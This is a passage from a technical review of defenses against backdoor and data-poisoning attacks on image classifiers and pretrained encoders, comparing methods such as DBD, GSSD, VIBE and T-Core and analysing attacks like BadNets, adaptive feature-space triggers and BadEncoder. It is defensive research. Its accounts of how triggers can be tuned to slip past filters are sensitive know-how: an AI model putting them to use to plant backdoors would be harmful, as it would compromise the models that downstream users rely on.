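| Components | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Blur | 92.6% | 8.9% |
| Learning from excluded classes | 86.4% | 1.2% |
| Blending | 93.9% | 26.7% |
| All three | 93.4% | 2.5% |

Blur alone removes most of the backdoor, which suggests that this trigger depends on fine detail. An attacker who knew about the blur could try a coarser pattern. With MixMatch, the full defense lowered the grid attack's success rate from 96.8% to 1.1%, but it also lowered clean accuracy from 94.2% to 89.4%. On CIFAR-100, the grid attack still succeeded 21.3% of the time when the attacker poisoned every picture of the target class.

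Wang, Geng and colleagues also found that the grid was much less effective in a network pretrained on clean ImageNet pictures, especially early in training. A network that already recognizes the classes gains less from learning a trigger. DBD's pretraining might have a similar effect, although its encoder also learns from the triggered pictures.

Backdoor Invalidator needs clean labels, especially against blending attacks. Wang, Geng and colleagues list poisoning of both the labeled and unlabeled data as an open limitation, which is the situation in DBD. They compared their method with fine-tuning, fine-pruning, NAD and ABL, but not with DBD or ASD. Poisoning unlabeled data also affects methods that use no labels, such as the clustering networks in *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026).

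Connor and Emanuele suggest another defense, dropping the pictures whose pseudo-labels change rapidly during training, but they did not test it. This targets the sudden switch to the target class and needs no trusted labels, so a defender could add it to DBD's third stage. But it would mainly remove the difficult pictures that strengthen the backdoor. Triggered horse pictures that the network labels "horse" from early on would stay, and the attack reached a 73.7% success rate with pictures that had no added noise. Clean pictures near the border between two classes also change pseudo-labels as the network improves, so the rule would lower accuracy somewhat.

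## Inferring the true labels instead of discarding them

In semi-supervised training, the network predicts the missing labels itself, so a network with a partial backdoor can predict the attacker's label. Other defenses infer the true label from features learned without labels and train the classifier on the inferred labels. A truck image with the trigger then stays in the training set with the label "truck", and the network learns from it that the trigger doesn't mean "cat".

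### A vote among neighbors

The cleansing method of Wang and colleagues, whose neighbor vote on SimCLR features appeared earlier as a filter, also corrects labels. Here is an invented vote with ten neighbors instead of 2,500:

| Picture | Given label | Labels of its neighbors | Winner's share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship | ship | 9 ship, 1 airplane | 0.9 | Keep |
| Truck with the patch | cat | 9 truck, 1 cat | 0.9 | Relabel as "truck" |
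| Cat that looks like a dog | cat | 5 dog, 4 cat, 1 deer | 0.5 | Remove |
| Dog with the patch | cat | 5 cat, 4 dog, 1 frog | 0.5 | Keep, with the false label |

If the vote matches the given label, the defender keeps the picture. If it doesn't, the defender relabels the picture only when the winning label's share of the vote is above a threshold, here 0.8, and otherwise removes it. The threshold is the 80th percentile of the winning shares among the accepted pictures, so the defender doesn't have to guess how many pictures are poisoned. A second version replaces the vote with an "energy" score. For picture i and each label, the score is the average of exp(z_i · z_k/τ) over all pictures k with that label, where z is a feature vector. The defender picks the label with the highest score.

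The fourth row shows why relabeling matters. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 BadNets pictures, only about 32 of them passed the vote, but a network trained on the filtered set still had an attack success rate of 68.9%. With relabeling but no filtering, the rate was 79.8%. With both steps it was 4.2%, because the relabeled pictures counteracted the ones that passed the vote.

Across four dirty-label attacks, the voting version had attack success rates of 2.6% to 4.2%, compared with 0.7% to 1.5% for DBD in the same experiments. Clean accuracy was about 92% for both. DBD did worse when the attacker poisoned more pictures, and with a faint chessboard pattern over the whole picture, DBD's attack success rate rose to nearly 100%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to DBD's repeated filtering. Their method filters once, so poisoned pictures that slip through can't cause a later round of filtering to let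 in more.

### One density per class

A vote only measures which labels are nearby. Sabolić, Grubišić and Šegvić (2024), in *Backdoor Defense through Self-Supervised and Generative Learning*, instead model what the features of each class look like. Their method, GSSD, trains a SimCLR encoder on the poisoned set and then fits a separate normalizing flow to the features of the pictures with each label. A normalizing flow is an invertible network that turns a feature vector z into a vector u that follows a standard bell curve. The density of z is then

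p(z) = p(u) · |det(∂u/∂z)|,

where the determinant accounts for how much the network stretches or compresses the space around z. A high density under the "truck" flow means that the picture looks like the pictures labeled "truck".

They found that attacks affect label-free features in two ways. Some attacks, such as BadNets, Blended and WaNet, barely move a picture's features, so a truck picture with the trigger stays among the other trucks. They call this non-disruptive poisoning. Disruptive attacks push the triggered pictures away from all the classes. Their main example is the label-consistent attack, which distorts pictures of the target class, but a strong BadNets attack on 30 ImageNet classes was disruptive too.

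For the label-consistent attack, this differs from Huang and colleagues' finding that the triggered pictures were scattered over different areas. One possible reason is that GSSD's tests used a trigger with a 3×3 pattern in all four corners, which random crops remove less often than a single small patch.

The defender first looks for the target class. Under a non-disruptive attack on "cat", the "cat" flow also learns from trucks, ships and frogs, so it gives unusually high densities to pictures with other labels. Under a disruptive attack, many pictures in the target class have almost no density under any other class's flow. The defender then computes, for each picture in the suspected class y,

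s(z) = p_y(z) / (largest density under any other class).

Three invented pictures with the label "cat" show how to read it:

| Picture | Density under "cat" | Highest density under another class | Ratio s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | 8 | 0.5 | 16 |
| Truck with the patch | 2 | 9 (truck) | 0.2 |
| Distorted cat with a trigger | 6 | 0.001 | 6,000 |

The poisoned pictures have the lowest ratios in the non-disruptive case and the highest in the disruptive case. The paper's text has this reversed, which doesn't follow from its definition of s.

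In the non-disruptive case, the defender keeps the labels of the least suspicious 30% of the target class, ignores the middle 55%, and gives the most suspicious 15% the label of the other class with the highest density. In the disruptive case, the defender keeps only 15% and doesn't relabel, since no other class fits the pictures. The defender trains a new network on the kept pictures and all the other classes, then fine-tunes it for two epochs on any relabeled pictures.

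The fine-tuning does much of the work:

| Training on CIFAR-10 | BadNets | Blended | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| All poisoned data | 100% | 98.3% | 99.1% |
| All poisoned data, then fine-tuning on relabeled pictures | 1.5% | 1.3% | 3.5% |
| Cleaned data only | 95.9% | 51.0% | 5.3% |
| Cleaned data, then fine-tuning on relabeled pictures | 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.4% |

So two epochs of training on relabeled pictures can remove a complete backdoor, while a fairly good filter alone can leave one almost intact, as it did in the 2022 experiment.

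Relabeling a fixed 15% of the pictures with the target label introduces errors when few of them are poisoned. At a 1% poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, about 5,500 pictures have the target label and only 500 are poisoned. The defender relabels about 825, so at least 325 real members of the class get a wrong label. This caps the accuracy of the new labels at about 61%. The measured accuracy was 42.1% and 36.5% for the patch and Blended versions of the attack by Qi and colleagues, compared with 88% to 93% for four attacks at a 10% rate. Sabolić and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to these attacks making poisoned and clean pictures more alike, but the cap explains part of the gap. Both attacks still succeeded only 0.2% of the time.

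GSSD depends on finding the target class. With 50 BadNets images, a poisoning rate of 0.1%, it found no target class, and the attack succeeded 99.1% of the time, the same as with no defense. ASD also failed, with an attack success rate of 93.4%, but DBD held that rate to 2.5%. GSSD also assumes a single target class, so it doesn't cover all-to-all attacks.

### The true label as a hidden variable

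Both methods make a final decision about each label before training the classifier. VIBE (Variational Inference for Backdoor Elimination), which Sabolić and colleagues published in 2025, keeps revising its guesses as the classifier improves. The defender observes the label in the dataset, y, and has to infer the true label, l.

The model has two parts. The classifier p(l | x) gives the probability of each true class for a picture x. The second part, p(y | l, x), describes how true labels turn into the labels in the dataset. Together they give the probability of the observed label, and training should make this as high as possible over all N pictures:

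Σ_i ln Σ_l p(y_i | l, x_i) · p(l | x_i).

Take a triggered truck with the label "cat" at a 5% poisoning rate, where about 5.6% of trucks carry that label. Suppose the model has learned this share and gives real cats the label "cat" with probability 1. If the classifier gives the picture a probability of 0.95 for "truck" and 0.01 for "cat", the two explanations have these weights:

- truck with a false label: 0.95 × 0.056 = 0.053
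- cat with a true label: 0.01 × 1 = 0.010

"Truck" is about five times as likely as "cat", so the method chooses it over the given label. If the classifier were less sure, giving "truck" a probability of 0.90 and "cat" 0.06, the weights would be 0.050 and 0.060, and the method would keep the false label.

The logarithm of a sum is awkward to maximize, so VIBE uses a lower bound. For any guess q_i(l) about the true label of picture i, with probabilities that add up to 1,

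ln Σ_l p(y_i | l, x_i) p(l | x_i) ≥ Σ_l q_i(l) · ln [ p(y_i | l, x_i) p(l | x_i) / q_i(l) ].

This is Jensen's inequality. For the truck, the left side is ln 0.063, or −2.76. The two sides are equal only when q is proportional to the two weights, which gives "truck" 0.84 and "cat" 0.16. Putting all the probability on "truck" lowers the right side to −2.93, and putting it all on "cat" lowers it to −4.61. Expectation-maximization trains the network by alternating between improving q with the network fixed (the E-step) and improving the network with q fixed (the M-step).

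### Assigning labels by optimal transport

Maximizing the bound for each picture separately can produce useless inferred labels. If p(y | l, x) can predict the given label from the picture alone, the model can infer the label "cat" for every picture and still explain all the given labels with high likelihood.

VIBE therefore chooses the labels for all pictures at once. Let P be a table with one row per picture and one column per class, whose entries are the weights p(y_i | l, x_i) p(l | x_i). Let Q be a table of the same shape with entries q_i(l)/N. The E-step finds the Q that minimizes

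−Σ Q ln P − (1/λ) H(Q),

where H is the entropy, which is larger when the labels are less certain. Each row of Q must add up to 1/N, and each column must add up to π_l, the expected share of class l. This is an optimal transport problem: each picture sends out the same amount of mass, each class can receive only its share, and sending mass to an unlikely class is expensive.

Suppose there are two pictures and two classes that should each receive half. The weights, scaled to add up to 1 for each picture, are:

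| Picture | Weights: truck, cat | Label without the column rule | With the rule, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4, 0.6 | cat | truck 0.71, cat 0.29 |
| B | 0.1, 0.9 | cat | truck 0.29, cat 0.71 |

Without the rule, both pictures are labelled cats. With it, one of them has to get a different label, and changing A's label worsens the overall fit less than changing B's. At λ = 25, the value VIBE uses, A is labelled a truck and B a cat with near certainty.

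The same rule works against poisoned data. At a 5% poisoning rate, 7,500 CIFAR-10 pictures carry the label "cat". If each class has a tenth of the pictures, at most 5,000 can keep that label. The rule relabels the ones that look least like cats, which should mostly be the trucks, ships and frogs with the trigger.

The solution has the form Q = diag(u) · P^λ · diag(v), where P^λ raises every entry of P to the power λ. The Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm finds it by alternately rescaling the rows and columns until both have the required sums. VIBE repeats the E-step every 1,000 steps during its 30,000 training steps.

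VIBE learns the shares π during training, so in principle they could drift toward one class. The formula π = softmax(0.02·θ) makes that slow. For one class's share to rise from 10% to 20%, its entry in θ would have to exceed the others by about 40. Slow drift suits datasets with classes of similar size, such as CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The paper has no experiments on GTSRB, whose classes differ a lot in size and where DBD failed against two attacks.

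### Updating the classifier

In the M-step, the defender trains the network by gradient descent to minimize

Σ_i [ −Σ_l q_i(l) ln p(l | x_i) − Σ_l q_i(l) ln p(y_i | l, x_i) ].

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy with the inferred labels, and the second teaches the model how labels become corrupted. The encoder turns a picture into a vector v of length 1, and every class has two learned vectors, μ for the true label and η for the given one. The two parts of the model are

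p(l | x) ∝ π_l · exp(κ μ_l · v) and p(y | l, x) ∝ exp(ν η_y · (μ_l + v)),

with κ and ν set to 10 or 20 depending on the number of classes. At test time the defender uses only the first part.

In a simpler version, the second part leaves out v, so the given label depends only on the true class. This version can reveal the attacker's rule. After an all-to-all attack on CIFAR-10, the learned p(y | l) resembled the actual shift by one class. In the full version, the given label can also depend on the picture's features. If the encoder represents the trigger, the model can learn that pictures with the trigger tend to be labeled "cat" whatever they show, so their label is no longer evidence of a cat.

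This kind of training can settle on a poor solution if it starts from a bad point, so VIBE begins with an encoder that the defender pretrains on the poisoned pictures without labels, here using a method called All4One. Before training, VIBE also groups the pictures by their features and removes the most distant group if it lies beyond a threshold. This step targets the disruptive attacks and lowered the success rate of the label-consistent attack from 14.0% to 6.0%.

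### Results on CIFAR-10

The 2024 and 2025 papers share a group, a network (ResNet-18), a target class and most attack settings, so their results fit in one table. The 2025 comparison leaves out GSSD. The figures are attack success rates:

| Attack | No defense | DBD | ASD | GSSD | VIBE, simple | VIBE, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Blended | 98.3% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 8.7% | 0.0% |
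| WaNet | 98.0% | 0.4% | 1.2% | 1.4% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Frequency | 100% | 2.6% | 100% | not tested | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Qi and colleagues, patch | 80.9% | 1.8% | 100% | 0.2% | 1.1% | 8.6% |
| Qi and colleagues, Blended | 64.9% | 99.9% | 93.9% | 0.2% | 36.7% | 9.0% |
| Label-consistent | 99.9% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.1% | 5.3% | 6.0% |
| All-to-all BadNets | 91.5% | 0.6% | 2.2% | not tested | 0.6% | 1.2% |

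Of the methods here, only the full version of VIBE was tested on all eight attacks without a complete failure. On the six attacks that GSSD was also tested on, GSSD has a lower average attack success rate, 0.5% compared with 4.1% for full VIBE. VIBE has higher average clean accuracy there, 94.2% compared with 92.6%.

The 2025 paper claims that VIBE improves on ABL, the best earlier defense on CIFAR-10, by more than 12 points. The paper lists an average attack success rate of 16.0% against ABL, but its eight results average 12.2%, so the improvement is about 9 points. Most of it comes from one attack, the Blended version by Qi and colleagues, which succeeded against ABL 81.9% of the time.

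That attack poisons only 1% of the pictures, which may explain some of simple VIBE's trouble with it. At that rate only about 1.1% of trucks have the label "cat", so in the calculation above "truck" and "cat" would nearly tie even with a confident classifier. But the patch version poisons the same share of pictures, and simple VIBE stopped it. With BadNets, the paper reports that VIBE stays robust at low poisoning rates where the other defenses weaken, and that 99% of the labels it infers on CIFAR-10 are correct.

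The 2024 paper's DBD figures for BadNets, Blended and WaNet are probably copied from the original DBD paper, since they match to the second decimal. ASD's results differ between papers. On faces, the 2024 paper reports attack success rates of 98.1% for BadNets and 96.5% for WaNet under ASD, while Gao and colleagues had measured an average of 0.5%.

### More classes

On CIFAR-100 and the 30 ImageNet classes, the experiments covered BadNets, Blended, WaNet and the frequency attack. These are averages, with clean accuracy first and attack success rate second:

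| Dataset | No defense | DBD | ASD | VIBE, simple | VIBE, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 72.7% / 98.7% | 66.0% / 25.2% | 69.4% / 15.5% | 74.3% / 3.5% | 73.9% / 0.5% |
| ImageNet, 30 classes | 91.1% / 98.3% | 90.2% / 0.5% | 89.3% / 4.7% | 97.2% / 0.1% | 96.8% / 0.1% |

DBD's CIFAR-100 average comes from a single failure, against the frequency attack. On the ImageNet classes, DBD is nearly as safe as VIBE, and the two differ mainly by seven points of clean accuracy. Pretraining may explain some of that gap, since VIBE used All4One and DBD used its own standard settings.

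The test on the full ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and 1.2 million training pictures, removes this difference because both methods used the same frozen encoder, DINOv2, pretrained on outside data. It included the three standard attacks and two versions of an attack that targets many classes at once. DBD averaged 81.6% clean accuracy and 1.0% attack success, simple VIBE 83.0% and 0.0%, and full VIBE 81.3% and 0.1%. DBD's highest attack success rate was 4.3%, against Blended. But the attacks were weak in this setting, succeeding at most 9.1% of the time against a plain linear layer trained on all the poisoned labels, so the test gives little evidence of how well either defense resists a strong attack.

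The authors also pretrained a ResNet-50 on poisoned ImageNet itself. They report an attack success rate of 0.1% with VIBE and much higher clean accuracy than with DBD.

### Two attacks in one training set

When the attacker put BadNets and the label-consistent attack into the same copy of CIFAR-10, both succeeded against DBD, as described earlier. Against simple VIBE, BadNets succeeded 1.2% of the time and the label-consistent attack 1.7%, with 93.8% clean accuracy. Against full VIBE, the rates were 1.8% and 2.2%, with 93.5% clean accuracy. The label-consistent attack succeeded more often against VIBE when it was used alone than in the mixture. The paper doesn't explain why, and it doesn't test ASD on the mixture.

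### Attacks aimed at the features

All these methods assume that the encoder still gives a picture of a truck features similar to those of other trucks after a trigger is added. Abbasi and colleagues warn in their survey that poisoned pictures that resemble the target class can pass checks on whether labels fit. All three papers test this with a similar adaptive attack, in which the attacker trains a substitute encoder and searches for a trigger that moves the features of triggered pictures as close as possible to the target class's average.

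| Defense | Trigger | No defense | With defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbor vote | 3×3 patch | 96.1% | 9.1% |
| Neighbor vote | 7×7 patch | 100% | 11.8% |
| Neighbor vote | 11×11 patch | 99.9% | 33.4% |
| GSSD | Overlay on the whole picture, 20% opacity | 100% | 0.3% |
| VIBE | Faint overlay on the whole picture | 99.2% | 0.6% |

With the energy score instead of the vote, the 11×11 patch reached 37.9%. GSSD classified the attack it was tested against as disruptive and filtered out all the poisoned pictures. The GSSD paper suggests that a trigger strong enough to move pictures toward the target class also makes them resemble one another, so they stand out as a group. That may be true of an overlay, but larger patches were more successful, so a stronger trigger can also help the attacker. None of the attackers trained the substitute encoder on the poisoned pictures, although the defender's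 encoder learns from them.

A more serious test is an attack on the pretraining itself. Sabolić and colleagues poisoned CIFAR-10 with CTRL, the frequency trigger designed for self-supervised learning, and trained a SimCLR encoder on it. They repeated the test with MIMIC, a method designed to make pretraining more robust:

| Pretraining | Linear layer: clean accuracy / attack success | DBD | VIBE |
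|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 81.0% / 64.3% | 51.4% / 30.6% | 84.5% / 26.8% |
| SimCLR with MIMIC | 61.9% / 7.7% | 49.8% / 0.0% | 71.6% / 4.2% |

VIBE is far more accurate than DBD, and the paper attributes the gap to DBD's discarded labels. But VIBE doesn't stop the attack, which still succeeds on more than a quarter of triggered pictures. MIMIC lowers that share but is 13 points less accurate. GSSD has no such test.

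CTRL worked when the poisoned images were stored as 32-bit floating-point numbers but had no effect when they were stored as 8-bit pixel values. This may be another reason, besides blur, why its success rates differ so much between papers. An attacker who publishes normal image files on the web would need a trigger that still works after pixel values are rounded to 8 bits.

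## Frozen encoders pretrained on other data

If a defender pretrains an encoder on the untrusted images, an attacker may be able to plant the trigger in it, as the CTRL attack did. It takes less work to download an encoder that someone else pretrained on other data, freeze it, and train only a classification layer on the untrusted set.

Poisoned pictures can't change a frozen encoder's features, so the encoder learns nothing from a patch pasted on every picture of one class. But the downloaded encoder may already respond a little to the trigger. A linear layer can turn even a small shift in the features into a backdoor if clean pictures hardly vary in the direction of that shift, as the earlier calculation with d/σ showed.

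### Attack success on frozen features

On the full ImageNet with a frozen DINOv2 encoder, no attack that Sabolić and colleagues tried succeeded more than 9.1% of the time against a plain linear layer. Attacks succeeded far more often against the smaller encoders in *Secure Transfer Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which froze a ResNet-18 and trained a small classifier on top. In most tests, 20% of the pictures with the target label were poisoned, which on CIFAR-10 is 1,250 pictures, or 2.5% of the training set. With an encoder pretrained on STL-10 with SimCLR, BadNets succeeded 92.2% of the time and Blended 89.1%, at about 85% clean accuracy.

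They also tested traffic signs with an encoder pretrained on CIFAR-10, and ten ImageNet classes with an encoder pretrained on 100 ImageNet classes. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then attack success rate, in percent:

| Attack | GTSRB | Ten ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 81.8 / 95.0 | 85.1 / 92.9 |
| TaCT | 82.0 / 89.2 | 85.9 / 95.0 |
| Blended | 81.3 / 90.4 | 85.0 / 40.4 |
| SIG (clean-label) | 81.9 / 74.4 | 86.3 / 55.3 |
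| Qi and colleagues, Blended | 80.9 / 69.7 | 86.4 / 24.1 |
| Qi and colleagues, patch | 78.5 / 28.2 | 85.7 / 6.5 |
| WaNet | 80.7 / 8.8 | 85.7 / 3.3 |

In TaCT, the trigger works only on pictures of one source class. The attacker also adds it to pictures from a few other classes and leaves their labels correct.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the weak results for WaNet and the two attacks by Qi and colleagues to triggers that differ from picture to picture. That fits the attacks by Qi and colleagues but not WaNet, which applies the same warp to every picture. WaNet more likely failed because encoders trained to match altered views mostly ignore a slight warp, as they did in the tests of INACTIVE.

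These attack success rates are surprisingly high compared with Huang and colleagues' results. Their linear layer on a frozen SimCLR encoder gave rates of 5% to 12%, although the encoder had trained on the poisoned CIFAR-10 pictures themselves. Here the encoder had seen neither CIFAR-10 nor the trigger, and the attacks succeeded about nine times in ten. One difference is the classifier, which has three layers in the newer experiments. If there are nonlinear steps between the layers, as is usual, it can pick up signs of a trigger that a linear probe would miss. Another difference is that an encoder trained on the poisoned set has had to tell triggered pictures apart by their content, while a downloaded encoder has not. Nobody has tested these two factors separately, so either could be the main cause. The network type probably isn't the main cause, because a frozen vision transformer was also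 vulnerable, with attack success rates of 87.6% for BadNets and 82.5% for Blended.

### Why the usual detectors fail here

When Zhang and colleagues trained the whole network on poisoned CIFAR-10, the poisoned pictures formed a clear group in the t-SNE map. When they trained only the classifier, the group's boundary blurred or disappeared, but the backdoor still worked.

This breaks detectors that look for a separate group. On CIFAR-10, activation clustering found 71.9% of the BadNets pictures but none of the Blended ones, and BadNets still succeeded 76.0% of the time after the defender removed the flagged pictures. Confusion training, which uses trusted pictures to make a network forget the normal classes so that only the backdoor remains, found no poisoned pictures, even with 1,000 trusted ones.

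ABL fails for a different reason. On frozen features, the classifier learned BadNets pictures about as fast as clean ones, and Blended pictures more slowly. None of the 392 lowest-loss pictures that ABL isolated on GTSRB was poisoned. Unlearning them cut clean accuracy from 77.5% to 46.7%, and BadNets still succeeded 64.9% of the time. FT-SAM, which repairs a finished model by fine-tuning, did no better. Given a clean set a tenth the size of GTSRB, it cut clean accuracy from about 80% to between 19% and 23%.

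The comparison covers 14 existing defenses but leaves out DBD, because DBD requires pretraining the encoder.

### Growing a trusted core

Zhang and colleagues instead propose Trusted Core (T-Core), a four-step method that starts with a few pictures that are very probably clean and adds to them.

First, the defender trains the classifier on all the data and records how each picture activates several layers. Within each class, the defender clusters the pictures separately in each layer and keeps only those that fall in the largest cluster in every layer. For each remaining picture, the defender lists its 50 nearest neighbors in each layer and counts the neighbors of the same class that appear in all the lists. A typical truck might have 30 such neighbors, while a truck that has the patch and is labeled "cat" should have few. The 1% of pictures in each class with the highest counts become seeds.

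Second, the defender trains a fresh classifier on the other pictures while also feeding it the seeds with random wrong labels. With X and Y a batch of untrusted pictures and their labels, X′ a batch of seeds and Y* the wrong labels, the loss is

λ·ℓ(h(X), Y) + (1 − λ)·ℓ(h(X′), Y*).

The wrong labels keep the classifier from learning the normal classes, so clean pictures end up with the highest losses, and the defender adds those to the seeds. DBD does the opposite and treats a high loss as a reason to discard a label. Repeating this selection enlarges the trusted set to 10% or 20% of the data (the paper gives both figures).

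Third, the defender looks for suspicious channels in the encoder. The defender changes only the encoder's normalization parameters to raise the loss on the whole dataset, until training accuracy drops below 20%. The defender then masks each channel with a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights to restore accuracy on the trusted pictures. Finally, the defender resets the 10% of channels with the lowest weights, because they contribute least to the clean task.

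Finally, the defender trains the classifier and the reset channels on the trusted set while adding pictures to it. For ten rounds, the defender adds the lowest-loss pictures of each class, and for the next ten, the lowest-loss pictures overall. The defender then uses ASD's test and adds the pictures whose loss falls least. Training stops when the set covers 90% of the data.

### How well T-Core works

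The seeds were entirely clean in 212 of 225 tests across five datasets, with up to 30% of the target class poisoned. The first step assumes that clean pictures outnumber poisoned ones in every class. The highest rate tested on CIFAR-10 put 2,142 poisoned pictures in the target class, fewer than the 2,500 that Huang and colleagues used. If 5% of a traffic-sign training set were poisoned, about two-thirds of the labels in a target class of average size would be false, and the largest cluster might then be the poisoned one.

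The second step is accurate only while the trusted set is small. On CIFAR-10, a set of 5,000 pictures contained at most two poisoned ones under each of the seven attacks. A set of 25,000 contained 32 for BadNets, 94 for Blended and 387 for WaNet. DBD's half of the same dataset contained 8, 6 and 38 respectively, although DBD's training data had twice as many poisoned pictures.

Against dataset poisoning, the complete T-Core method kept the success rate of every attack to at most 3.0% on GTSRB and 3.9% on the ten ImageNet classes. Clean accuracy fell by one to six points on the ImageNet classes but rose on GTSRB, from about 81% to between 91% and 94%, because the defender had retrained a tenth of the encoder's channels. This retraining loses some of the protection of a frozen encoder, since the retrained channels can learn a trigger if poisoned pictures get into the data used to retrain them.

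The stopping point shows how little it takes. With Blended on CIFAR-10, the results were:

| Share of data in the final training set | Poisoned pictures in it | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 80.6% | 2.3% |
| 85% | 5 | 82.3% | 3.7% |
| 90% | 13 | 87.4% | 5.9% |
| 95% | 88 | 86.6% | 79.4% |
| 97% | 568 | 85.5% | 71.5% |

The 90% setting suits attacks that poison 2.5% of the data. At a 10% poisoning rate, which several of the papers discussed earlier use, the set could stay clean only if the sorting made no mistakes.

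Zhang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the first step and has the encoder and the dataset. The attacker searches for a faint pattern that moves pictures close to the target class's seeds in several layers at once. With pixel changes of up to 4, 8 and 12 out of 255, the attack succeeded 5.7%, 13.4% and 21.5% of the time. At 16, it succeeded 92.5% of the time, and 38 of the target class's roughly 62 seeds were poisoned pictures.

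### Using an outside model to check labels

An outside model can also check the labels instead of supplying the features. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of pictures and captions, can classify a picture without the untrusted labels by comparing it with short texts such as "a photo of a truck". If CLIP gives a patched truck labeled "cat" a probability of 0.95 for "truck" and 0.01 for "cat", the cross-entropy is 4.6 for the given label and 0.05 for "truck".

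*CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) checks labels with CLIP and uses entropy to separate the poisoned samples from the clean ones. Unlike DBD, it doesn't need a classifier that has learned from the false labels. Disagreement between CLIP and the labels can't by itself expose a clean-label attack, because CLIP should classify a triggered cat as a cat. The method also depends on CLIP being free of backdoors and recognizing the classes, and CLIP is more likely to recognize cats and trucks than 43 kinds of traffic sign.

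### A guarantee against false labels

None of these results guarantees protection against untested attacks. Levine and Feizi (2021) prove a guarantee for a narrower problem, in which the attacker changes only labels. Their method, SS-DPA, learns features from all the pictures without labels. It then divides the labels into k separate parts by a rule that depends only on the pictures, trains one classifier on each part, and has the classifiers vote.

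A changed label belongs to one part, so it can change at most one vote. The worst case is a vote that moves from the leading class a to a rival b, which narrows the gap by two. If n_c is the number of votes for class c and the class with the lower number wins ties, the prediction cannot change as long as the number of changed labels is at most

r = ⌊ ( n_a − max over b ≠ a of (n_b + 1[b < a]) ) / 2 ⌋,

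where 1[b < a] is 1 if b would win a tie and 0 otherwise.

If 250 classifiers vote on a picture of a truck, with 140 votes for "truck", 70 for "cat" and 40 spread over the other classes, then r is ⌊(140 − 71)/2⌋, or 34. The formula uses 71 because "cat" comes before "truck" in the CIFAR-10 list and would win a tie. After 34 changed labels, the vote is at worst 106 to 104, and "truck" still wins. A 35th could tie the vote at 105, and "cat" would win.

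The bound holds whichever labels the attacker picks, but it can't exceed 125 labels, or 0.25% of CIFAR-10, even if all 250 classifiers agree. The truck example from the first section involved 2,500 false labels. More classifiers would raise the limit, but each would have fewer labels to learn from and would make more mistakes.

The proof doesn't cover altered pictures, which a backdoor needs. Every classifier uses features learned from all the pictures, so one altered picture could change the encoder and therefore all 250 votes. It could also change which part a picture belongs to.

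A downloaded encoder would remove the first of these problems, since it doesn't depend on the untrusted pictures. If the rule assigns each picture to a part by its own content, replacing a picture can affect both the part that loses the old picture and the part that gains the new one. This can change up to two votes and narrow the gap by up to four. By the same counting argument, the prediction in the example would survive 17 replaced pictures, provided that the encoder is fixed and training always gives the same classifier for the same data.

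### Encoders backdoored by their supplier

All of this assumes an honest encoder. In BadEncoder, an attack that Jia, Liu and Gong published in 2022, the supplier of the encoder is the attacker. The attacker starts from a clean encoder f, chooses a reference picture r of the target class, such as a truck, and fine-tunes f into a new encoder f′ on some pictures of their own. The training pursues two goals:

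- f′(T(x)) should point the same way as f′(r) for any picture x with the trigger.
- f′(x) should stay close to f(x) for pictures without it.

A downstream user can then train a classifier on correctly labeled data and still get a backdoor, and checking that data won't reveal it. The classifier learns to label truck features as "truck", and the encoder gives truck features to a cat image that contains the trigger.

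Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers on five kinds of poisoned encoder with clean data:

| Attack on the encoder | How it works | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | Supplier fine-tunes the encoder | 97.6% to 99.6% |
| DRUPE | Same, but keeps triggered features spread out like clean ones | 80.5% to 98.1% |
| CTRL | Poisoned pretraining pictures | 6.5% to 44.9% |
| Patch on one class | Poisoned pretraining pictures | 36.5% |
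| CorruptEncoder | Poisoned pretraining pictures | 58.5% |

The ranges cover different pairs of pretraining and downstream datasets. Editing the encoder directly is much more effective than poisoning its data. It also works on tasks the encoder wasn't trained for, such as recognizing house numbers after pretraining on CIFAR-10 pictures.

T-Core lowered the success rate to at most 6.5% in all 17 combinations. Clean accuracy rose in nine and fell in eight. On STL-10, it fell from 76.6% to 55.2% under BadEncoder, and the paper attributes the losses on this dataset to its small training set of 5,000 pictures. That can't be the whole reason, because accuracy also fell by 7 to 19 points on CIFAR-10, which has ten times as many training pictures.

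### Checking each input

A user who can only query an encoder through a paid service can't filter its channels, so several defenses inspect its input images and output feature vectors instead.

*TrojanDec* (Liu, Wang and Jia, 2025) covers one square of the picture at a time with random pixels and compares the resulting feature vector with that of the original picture. In the paper's example, similarity was mostly above 0.9 when the square missed the trigger, and mostly below 0.7 when it covered at least a quarter of it. The similarities therefore form two clusters for a triggered picture and one for a clean picture. If there are two, the method fills in the square that changed the features most, using a diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise step by step. The method needs no clean data, but its design assumes that the trigger is a patch.

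*DEFUSE* makes no assumption about the trigger's shape. The defender fine-tunes a diffusion model on clean pictures to generate a picture from the suspect encoder's feature vector. Given a picture of a truck without a trigger, the model generates a different truck. If the picture has a trigger and the attacker's target is "banana", the model should generate a banana or something meaningless. A trusted encoder (DINOv2) then compares the original with the generated picture, and the defender flags the input if the similarity is low. Comparing pixels works much worse, because two pictures of similar trucks can differ in almost every pixel.

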